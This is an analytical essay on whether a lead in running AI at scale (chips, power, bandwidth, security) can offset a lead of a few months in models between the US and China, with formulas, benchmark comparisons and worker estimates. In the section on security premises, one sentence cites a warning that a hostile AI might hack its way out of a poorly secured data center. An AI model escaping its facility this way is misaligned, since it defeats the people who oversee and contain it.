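# Can a Lead in Deploying AI Make Up for a Narrow Lead in Algorithms? The Role of Chips, Energy and Security

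## The argument and its premises

The United States and China, the two leading builders of advanced artificial intelligence, are usually compared by the quality of their models. Some analysts think this is the wrong comparison because a country gains from AI by running a great deal of it, which takes chips, electricity and secure facilities. They argue that a lead of a few months in model quality brings little by itself. If they are right, a country with more capacity to run AI can make up for being slightly behind in research.

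### Training a model and running it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is basically an enormous collection of numbers called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to dials. During training, an algorithm turns the dials as the model works through vast amounts of text, until the model gets good at predicting what comes next. This takes a lot of computing power, or compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

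At the end of training the developer has a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing. Running it is another matter.

Running a finished model to do work is inference. The model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a small piece of text, often part of a word), and for each token the chip has to read the weights out of its memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each one. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, turned this into a formula for serving many users. In the simplest case, one chip holds the whole model and the conversations are short:

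time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes the chip reads from memory per second, C the operations it performs per second, and b the number of requests it handles together. The first term is the time the chip spends reading weights. It reads them once for the whole batch, so while the batch is small, another request adds little time. The second term is the time spent on arithmetic, which grows with every request. The terms are equal at b = pC / 2B. Beyond that point, another request makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token, so it is better to start a second copy of the model on a second chip.

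According to its published specifications, Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2023, can perform about 990 trillion operations and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. With two bytes per weight, the limit is about 295 requests. Real systems are more complicated, because long conversations take up memory of their own and the biggest models need many chips per copy. But past some number of users, serving more of them still requires more chips.

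Newer models also need more chips per user because they reason at length before answering. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim gave the example of a model that used to reply in one second and now takes ten. During those ten seconds, nobody else can use the resources it is using.

All of this uses electricity, though the chips cost more. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites an estimate from the investment firm New Street Research that the yearly loss of value on chips and servers is about seven times the yearly electricity bill. Power still matters, however low its price, because a chip can't run without a power connection.

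By 2025, the total cost of running models rivaled or exceeded the cost of training them, Erdil notes. McKinsey expects that by 2030 running models will need more compute worldwide than training them, the South China Morning Post reports.

### Three kinds of lead

A country can be ahead in AI in at least three ways, and a lot of confusion comes from running them together.

An algorithmic lead means having better methods or models than a rival, and is usually measured by the number of months until the rival matches them. Deployment capacity is the amount of AI work a country or firm could run at once with the chips, power and facilities it can use. Adoption is how much firms, governments and armed forces use AI in their work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly splits the race into models, compute and applications, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion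 Report* separates frontier builders, infrastructure builders and users.

A developer can have a strong model without enough computers to meet demand for it, as happened to the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026. Its new model, Kimi K3, was close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the moment. It scored ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot published, and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Within 48 hours, requests had pushed Moonshot's computers close to their maximum, and the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions so that it could keep serving existing customers (TechNode, 2026). Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had dealt with the same shortage through prices, charging up to 12 times as much for the stronger version of its V4 model as for the weaker one. It blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity," according to ARY News'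 *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*.

Moonshot worked around its shortage by publishing the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware could run the model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a company doing this in effect unlocks computing capacity that other people have paid for. So a developer doesn't need to own all the capacity its model runs on. It is less clear whether the developer's home country gains much when a company in Texas or Singapore runs the model.

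Adoption can lag far behind frontier models and infrastructure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures adoption as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The United States leads in frontier models and in infrastructure, yet Microsoft ranked it 24th in the world in the second half of 2025, with 28.3%. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 33.0% and 21st place, against 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore, according to a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The measure is crude for present purposes because it counts a programmer who runs a dozen AI systems all day the same as a student who asked a chatbot a single question. Still, the ranking suggests that capacity does not automatically turn into use.

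The word "deployment" often covers both capacity and adoption, so analysts can describe the same two countries in opposite ways and both be right. JPMorganChase says the United States is betting on frontier capability while China pursues "deployment at scale", meaning rapid adoption at home and exports of cheap, good-enough models. Other analysts call the United States the deployment power because it has the chips.

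### Heim's essay

The clearest statement of the argument is Heim's April 2025 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. At the time, Heim led research on compute at a center within RAND, the American policy research organization, which republished the essay on May 2 as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

Heim starts by asking whether American export controls, the government's limits on selling technology abroad, had failed. They had restricted China's access to the best AI chips since 2022, but Chinese firms kept producing competitive models.

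Heim answers by comparing AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with only a few production lines can still make one excellent flagship product, but it can't make it in bulk, and each unit costs more. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over a huge volume and still has capacity to try new product lines. Training a single frontier model is like making the flagship. Heim points out that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute for this, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, likewise finds that most of AI labs' compute spending goes to experiments. A country with much less compute can therefore build a competitive model by concentrating enough of its compute on one project. The shortage becomes a problem when the country wants many companies at the frontier, many models in training at once, or a whole economy using the results.

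Heim also describes AI systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues one has never met. Heim argues that the number an economy can employ depends directly on its compute. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could put proportionally more of them to work in drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research itself. The resulting growth would strengthen the country further, compounding its advantage. Heim concludes that America's real moat is "the capacity to deploy and integrate AI in the economy at scale."

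That phrase covers both deployment and integration, and compute helps more with the first. Chips let a country deploy virtual employees, but integrating them means that hospitals, banks and factories reorganize their work around them. Microsoft's rankings suggest that this reorganization doesn't simply follow from owning the chips.

The essay's compute figures are also inconsistent. Its chart gives the United States 77% of the compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4, but the text has "roughly 10 times". Heim doesn't explain the difference, which matters because the lower ratio would make a virtual workforce more than a third smaller relative to the rival's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give shares for 2025 of about three-quarters and 14%, which imply a ratio closer to 5.4.

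Heim also predicted that China would likely match American models during 2025. That did not happen on Epoch AI's index, where Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, although Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index judged the gap to have "effectively closed" by the spring of 2026. The missed prediction does little harm to the argument, which is about what matters once models are close, but it makes the argument harder to test. If China had caught up, the years since would have shown how much a compute lead matters on its own. On Epoch AI's measure, the United States has kept its lead in both models and compute, so it is hard to separate their effects.

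### The premises

Heim's essay is mostly about chips, and it doesn't set the reasoning out in steps. With the points that other writers have added, the argument goes like this:

1. A lead of a few months in algorithms is worth a modest multiple of compute, and it soon fades.
2. Chips, energy and security limit how much AI a country can run.
3. Economic gain grows with the amount of AI a country runs.
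4. Being months ahead decides few uses of AI.

Conclusion: a lead in deployment can replace a narrow lead in algorithms.

Premise 1 can convert months into compute because better methods get the same result from fewer calculations, so a lead in methods can be measured by the extra compute a rival would need to make up for it. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. If the relationship is steady, six to nine months is worth between 1.8 and 5.6 times the compute. The low end of that range is modest, but the high end is not far short of the whole American advantage in Heim's chart.

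"Soon fades" is true of any particular model's edge, but not necessarily of the leader's. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. But the leader keeps releasing new models, and if another country stays seven months behind for three years, the lead has not faded in the sense that matters to that country.

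Premise 2 has a neat formulation from a group of Stanford authors, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*. They define a nation's deployed intelligence as

GDI = IPW × min(PA, PC)

where IPW is intelligence per watt (how much useful work the models and chips get out of each unit of power), PA is the power that can actually reach AI machines, and PC is the power the country's chips would draw if they all ran flat out. The smaller of the two sets the limit. A country with more power than chips has electricity to spare and nothing to plug in, which is how the authors see China. They think the United States is drifting toward the opposite problem.

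Security belongs in the premise, although the formula omits it, because whoever runs a valuable model has to keep its weights on working machines, where spies may try to steal them. Astral Codex Ten also warns that a hostile AI might hack its way out of a poorly secured data center. A country that takes either danger seriously can count only the facilities it can protect.

The virtual employees enter the argument in premise 3, and Heim makes the strong claim that their number rises in proportion to compute. That doesn't mean the gain rises in proportion too, because a firm gives its first hundred workers the most valuable jobs, and the thousandth may have little to do. The premise has some historical support in the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that great powers rise by spreading general technologies through their economies more than by inventing them first.

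People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to reject premise 4. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* defends a claim close to it, arguing that AI development has no finish line, that rivals can copy what the leader does, and that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Astral Codex Ten disagrees when it comes to superintelligence. It argues that China may plan to stay a year or two behind in models and win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories, but that an advantage in drones would matter much less if American models reached superintelligence first.

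The argument depends heavily on this last premise. The Stanford formula multiplies intelligence per watt by usable power, so doubling either has the same effect. That is reasonable for many tasks, but it fails for tasks that require a minimum level of ability, because running more copies of a model that can't do the task doesn't help.

### Two countries

Suppose country A's AI models are six to nine months ahead of country B's, but country B has seven times as much compute. The two countries have the same population and industries, and their firms are equally willing to use AI. Which country gains more from AI?

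The numbers in the thought experiment are close to real ones. Seven months is the average gap on Epoch AI's index, and a sevenfold American advantage in compute is within the range of estimates. But the thought experiment gives each side one lead, while in reality the United States has both.

Suppose country A's chips can run one million AI workers and country B's can run seven million. Both countries use them to check insurance claims, which either model does well enough, so B checks seven times as many. Both then turn to a drug design problem that only A's newer model can solve. B's extra workers don't help until its own model catches up six to nine months later. B can then use seven times as many workers on the problem, but by that time A's latest model can do something else that B's can't. The answer therefore depends on how much of the valuable work either model can do well enough, and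 on whether A can use its months ahead to gain a lasting advantage, such as a patent on the drug.

B could also spend part of its compute on research to try to close the gap in algorithms. Epoch AI notes that labs short of compute learn to be efficient, but that testing new algorithms often takes a lot of compute and some of the best inventions help most at large scale. A could build more chips, but that is slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up with the United States in chip production.

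## What a few months' lead in algorithms is worth

Better algorithms can let a country do the same work with less compute and do work that no model could do before. A rival with enough chips can make up for being less efficient. If its model needs twice as many calculations for a task, it can use twice as many chips. Extra chips are a poor substitute for new capabilities, as in the drug design example.

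### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave names to these two gains. They write a model's performance, p, as a function of i, the amount of money a developer spends on training:

p = f_a( f_h(i) )

Here f_h gives the number of calculations a budget buys, which depends on the chips, and f_a gives the performance those calculations achieve, which depends on the algorithms. Both improve over time. As they do, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

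Their example of the access effect is the falling cost of training a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. This cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect means that someone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could get a better program.

Pilz and colleagues then imagine three developers with large, medium and small budgets, who all learn of every improvement at the same moment. The large developer is the first to build a model with some new ability. Later improvements bring that ability within reach of the medium developer, and eventually of the small one. But the same improvements also help the large developer, which stays ahead because it has reached newer abilities by then.

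This supports premise 1 less strongly than it seems to, because it partly assumes the conclusion. If everyone learns of every improvement at once, nobody has an algorithmic lead, so compute decides who is in front. The paper later drops the assumption that improvements spread instantly, because the leading firms attract top researchers, often find improvements first and increasingly keep them to themselves.

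The performance effect also stops mattering once a task leaves no room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better algorithm for that job only saves compute. A lot of routine office work may turn out to be similar. For work like this, the whole value of an algorithmic lead is the chips it saves.

### Converting months into compute

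Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of g each year. A country that is L months behind then needs this many times as much compute to get the same result:

compute multiple = g^(L/12)

If g is 3, a country one year behind needs three times the compute, and a country six months behind needs about 1.7 times (the square root of three). Conversely, a country with M times the compute can make up for a lag of 12 × ln M / ln g months.

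| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Six months' lead is worth | Nine months' lead is worth | Sevenfold compute makes up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x compute | 1.7x compute | 34 months |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.3x | 21 months |
| 4x | 2.0x | 2.8x | 17 months |
| 8x | 2.8x | 4.8x | 11 months |
| 13x | 3.6x | 6.8x | 9 months |

The answer depends heavily on the choice of g. In the thought experiment, A's models are six to nine months ahead and B has seven times as much compute. If g is 3x a year, B needs 1.7 to 2.3 times as much compute as A for each piece of work, so it can still do three to four times as much work in total. If g is 13x a year, B needs 3.6 to 6.8 times as much compute for each piece of work. It can then do about twice as much work as A if it is six months behind, and about the same amount if it is nine months behind.

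The formula assumes that progress is steady and that more compute can always make up for worse methods. The second assumption is safe only for work that both countries' models can do.

### Which rate to use

The evidence about g comes partly from the compute that developers need for training and partly from the prices that users pay.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in training are single-digit multiples per year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an analysis of hundreds of language models in which algorithms raised training efficiency more than ten-thousandfold over ten years, which is 2.5x a year or a little more. Image recognition improved at about the same pace. According to Pilz and colleagues, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

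*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher estimates for language models, between 4x and 8x a year. It separates better algorithms from added compute by estimating how much compute helps by itself, using families of similar models in different sizes. Based on Meta's first LLaMA models, efficiency improved by 5x a year along the frontier of model capabilities and by 8x along the frontier of algorithmic quality. Based on LLaMA 2, both figures were 4x. These estimates are very uncertain, and one interval runs from 1x, or no progress, to 10x.

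Prices have fallen much faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice science exam on which OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question, a fall of roughly 80x a year, which is far above the average rate. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance.

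Much of this 13x annual fall in price comes from algorithmic progress, but not all of it, so the 13x rate overstates what a lead in algorithms is worth. Chips have also improved. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a fall of about 8.7x a year. Some of that may come from thinner profit margins, since a company that cuts its prices to win customers saves no compute.

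It also describes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a price index for the whole market from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for model quality, it finds that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of only about two. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used up tokens faster than tokens got cheaper. The 0.73 figure isn't solid either, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moves it by 0.49 log points a year, or two-thirds of the original estimate.

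A more direct check is to compare the running costs of Chinese and American models of similar ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier. If the 13x rate measured algorithmic progress alone, a model eight months behind should cost about 5.5 times as much to run as an up-to-date American model of equal ability. CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, which had a slightly lower overall score. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

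This comparison covers only one pair of models and uses posted prices, which DeepSeek could have set close to cost. Still, it suggests that a country can be well behind in its best models and not behind at all in the cost of ordinary work. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the price data, arguing that open-weight models are less of a threat than they seem because frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. That may well be true for a buyer choosing between o3 and Luna, but CAISI's test suggests that Chinese developers were keeping up with the price cuts.

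For an argument about deployment, the cost of running models matters more than the cost of training them, so the price evidence is more relevant, though messier. A rate of 3x to 9x a year seems reasonable. At that rate, a lead of six to nine months is worth 1.7 to 5.2 times the compute, close to the range that Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb implies. Country B keeps an advantage throughout that range, but at 5.2 times it can do only about a third more work than Country A.

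### Methods that need scale

These calculations treat g as the same for everyone, but it may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces most of the historical gain to two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The other was a better division of training compute between a larger model and more text. Under the paper's assumptions, they account for 88% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes bring larger gains to developers with more compute.

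If that pattern holds, a lead in methods is worth less to a country that can't run them at scale. Country A might have the better design but get only part of the benefit, while B would get more out of the same design as soon as it learned about it. This supports premise 1. It also makes the American lead over China look stronger, since the United States has both the better methods and the computers to exploit them.

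The finding depends on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also raises the possibility that efficiency improves faster at larger scales, but had too little data to test it in detail.

### How far ahead the United States is

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months. His estimate is consistent with two of the more careful measurements.

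The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The measurement is rough for an individual model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed about five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that 11-point range amounts to roughly nine months of progress, as much as the whole lead. Some of the error is probably common to all recent models and cancels out in comparisons between them. Even so, a claim that a particular Chinese release has cut the lead from seven months to five deserves little confidence.

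The other measurement is CAISI's. It treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many models on many tasks, and then looks up when American models first reached the ability of the Chinese one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro the answer was GPT-5, from about eight months earlier.

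In DeepSeek's own results, the same model looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. The difference came from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI had built, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are better evidence because developers can prepare a model for famous tests, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data. CAISI belongs to one side in this rivalry, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which made it harder to pick the ones where DeepSeek's model did badly.

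Other measurements put the two countries almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measured the gap at 2.7% and judged it nearly closed, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

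A few percent and eight months can both describe the same lead, because the gap between two models' scores shrinks when tests are easy. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives it about 12 times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model solves an easy task 95% of the time, the stronger one solves it 99.6% of the time, a gap of less than five percentage points. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 30% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 84% of the time, a gap of 54 percentage points, even though the difference in ability is the same. Readers can therefore infer little about the size of a lead from a headline percentage unless they know how hard the tests were.

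A country can be weeks behind in one AI skill and much further behind in another, and an average lag doesn't show the difference. In July 2026, analysts thought the Chinese model Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Days later, the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). On a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

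The average lag for open-weight models is shorter because it covers a different period. The four-month figure covers only the time since January 2026, while the seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023. Through May 2026, the best open-weight models on the index were Chinese, so China as a whole can't have been further behind than they were. On this index, the Chinese lag in early 2026 was therefore closer to four months than to seven. CAISI's estimate for the same spring is eight months, most likely because it used different tests.

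Even the four-month figure may understate how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI also measures the gap between open and closed models in points, and the average is eight, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two measures can differ this much because progress comes in jumps. When an American firm releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag in months counts only the time since American models passed the followers' current level. It doesn't show how long the followers will need to reach the new level.

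Claims about catching up with a single model have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days. On another index, however, it was still 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models.

The gap between American and Chinese models is only partly due to algorithms, because American developers also train with more compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about five points below GPT-5 with a sixteenth of its training compute. It came within about two points of Grok 4, from the American company xAI, with less than a hundredth of that model's training compute. The figures for the American models are speculative, and Moonshot may have learned from the outputs of stronger models. But if the figures are roughly right, Chinese methods are close to American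 ones, and a good part of the seven-month gap comes from chips. Converting the full seven months into compute and then comparing the result with America's compute advantage counts some of the same chips twice.

### How a lead leaks

Premise 1 also holds that an algorithmic lead soon fades, which depends on how rivals get hold of the leader's methods.

Published papers used to be the easiest way for methods to spread. In 2019, OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Since firms became secretive, methods have spread mainly through leaks, employees who change companies and rivals who invent the same thing independently, according to Pilz and colleagues. Staff moves can help either country. Freedom Frequency's Wang notes that higher salaries and better access to compute draw Chinese researchers to American labs, and any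 who return take their knowledge with them.

Releasing a model's weights lets others use its abilities but doesn't show them how the developer would build the next model. In early 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, so abilities shared this way mostly passed to the United States, where firms could run Chinese models on American chips.

Distillation is more useful to a follower. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model picks up part of the stronger one's ability, and its developer avoids much of the trial and error that the leader went through. This can make a developer look more efficient than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimates of algorithmic progress because those estimates are meant to relate each model's ability to the compute used in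 its own final training run.

Wang credits distillation with keeping Chinese labs close to American ones "for a while". If that is right, blocking distillation should widen the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months, and mentions a crackdown on distillation as one pressure on Chinese labs. Export controls are another, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the loss of distillation.

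Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, so the model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do. A developer can use it to stay close behind the leader but is unlikely to overtake the leader that way. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. Stealing the weights removes that requirement and gives the thief the whole model at once.

A firm can slow most of these leaks by not releasing its best model. Rivals can't distill a model they can't query, and they may not know what to imitate. Unreleased models also make the true lead longer than the one CAISI measures, because CAISI compares only publicly available models. Epoch AI's data include a mathematics system that Google DeepMind had not released by May 2026 and that has no score on the index.

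But a model that nobody outside the firm can use brings in no revenue and does nothing for hospitals or factories. To gain from its lead across the economy, a country has to let many people use its best models, and wide use gives rivals more chances to learn from them. A firm can avoid this trade-off if the model's most valuable use is inside the firm, for instance in AI research.

Leaks would hurt country A more than they hurt the United States. Chinese developers who obtain an American method have to apply it with far less compute, whereas B could apply A's methods with seven times as much compute as A has, and may get more out of them than A does.

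## How chips limit the amount of AI that can be run

In the thought experiment, country B has seven times as much compute as country A, so it can run seven times as many AI workers. Real chips don't translate into workers so directly, because a chip can be fast at arithmetic but slow at reading its memory, and training and running a model rely on these abilities in different proportions. A country far behind in compute for training may therefore be less far behind in compute for running models.

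### From chips to tokens

What an AI chip can do depends mostly on how many operations it performs per second, how much data its memory holds, and how fast it can read that memory, which is called its bandwidth. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires.

The chips' memory first has to hold the model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The best 2026 chip from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, holds 144 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least four chips.

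The memory also has to hold intermediate results from each conversation, called the KV cache, so that the system doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Kimi's cache for one user with about 8,500 tokens of text takes up roughly 280 megabytes. The cache grows in proportion to the text. An agent, meaning an AI program that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, may work from 128,000 tokens, which requires a cache of about 4 gigabytes.

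Running a model has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the user's whole input and builds the cache. It processes thousands of tokens in parallel, so the chip does many calculations with each weight it reads from memory, and arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Training also processes long stretches of text in parallel, so it too depends heavily on arithmetic speed. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights and the cache again for every token.

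Erdil's formula for short conversations left out the cache. With the cache, the formula for decode becomes

time per token = max( (W + bK) / B , bF / C )

Here W is the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of one user's cache and F the number of operations per token. As before, b is the number of requests the chips handle together, B the bandwidth and C the operations per second. A bigger batch still spreads the time spent reading the weights over more users, but each user has a separate cache, so the time spent reading caches grows with the number of users. When conversations are long, reading the caches can take up most of the total reading time, and bigger batches then help much less.

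In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can together read 576 trillion bytes per second, so reading Kimi's weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If inputs are 8,000 tokens long, each user adds about 0.0005 milliseconds of reading and 0.0003 milliseconds of arithmetic per token. Memory speed therefore limits decode, however many users there are. Prefill takes about one millisecond of arithmetic per user, and the memory easily keeps up.

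Operators can use the arithmetic units that sit idle during decode to run prefill for other requests. They can also use a small, fast model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all at once, so that one reading of the weights yields several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the rack can produce about 400,000 output tokens per second with both techniques, after adjusting for the losses seen in 111 real test runs.

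This rate falls to about one-fortieth when inputs are 16 times as long. All the GB200s and newer GB300s in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced about 20 billion tokens per second from inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million from inputs of 128,000. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, one rack can serve more than 11,000 short conversations at once, but only about 300 agents with long inputs, or roughly four per chip.

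### Why the gap can be smaller for running models

Most counts of compute use H100-equivalents, which compare chips by arithmetic power alone and leave out bandwidth. Nvidia's H20, for example, which was designed for China after the American government tightened its limits on arithmetic power in October 2023, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, its contemporary. But it has a lot of bandwidth, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says it is arguably better than the H100 for running models.

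China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in computing power. But according to Nvidia's published specifications, the H20 has a memory bandwidth of about 4 trillion bytes per second, somewhat more than the H100. Measured by bandwidth, which is the better guide for decode (the stage when a model generates its output), the same chips are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many.

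AI work has also been shifting toward tasks that need a lot of memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents with long inputs now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens while humans used 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). Most of the agents' tokens are text they have already read. In the test that Quilici and colleagues built from agents' coding work, more than 95% of the input was already in the cache. Reusing a cache saves the arithmetic of prefill, but the cache still takes up memory, and the chip has to read it for every new token.

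This should help a country whose chips have good bandwidth but weak arithmetic performance. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chips aren't good enough for training, but that "real competition is starting to emerge" in inference.

However, newer chips have also become better at running agents, and most of them go to the United States. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by memory and the connections between them as well as by arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. So a count in H100-equivalents understates China's capacity to run agents when it has many H20s, but it may also understate that of the United States when it has many of the newest racks.

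### From tokens to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do. It put OpenAI's total compute at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with about 44% of that, or 480,000, running models for users. Chips running models reach only a fraction of their top speed, so these would perform around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

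Epoch AI checked this estimate against ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter more for other software that uses OpenAI's models brings the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining both methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

It is harder to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. One estimate starts from the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 80 million AI workers. Another estimate uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for real tasks. On software tasks from METR, a research group that compares AI models with people by how long tasks take, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day, which lowers the number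 of AI workers to between 2.4 and 24 million.

Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is this wide because several uncertain numbers multiply each other:

| Assumption | Range | Effect on the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of top speed that the chips reach | 5% to 30% | 6x |
| Operations per GPT-5 token | 100 to 600 billion | 6x |
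| Tokens in a human working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33x |

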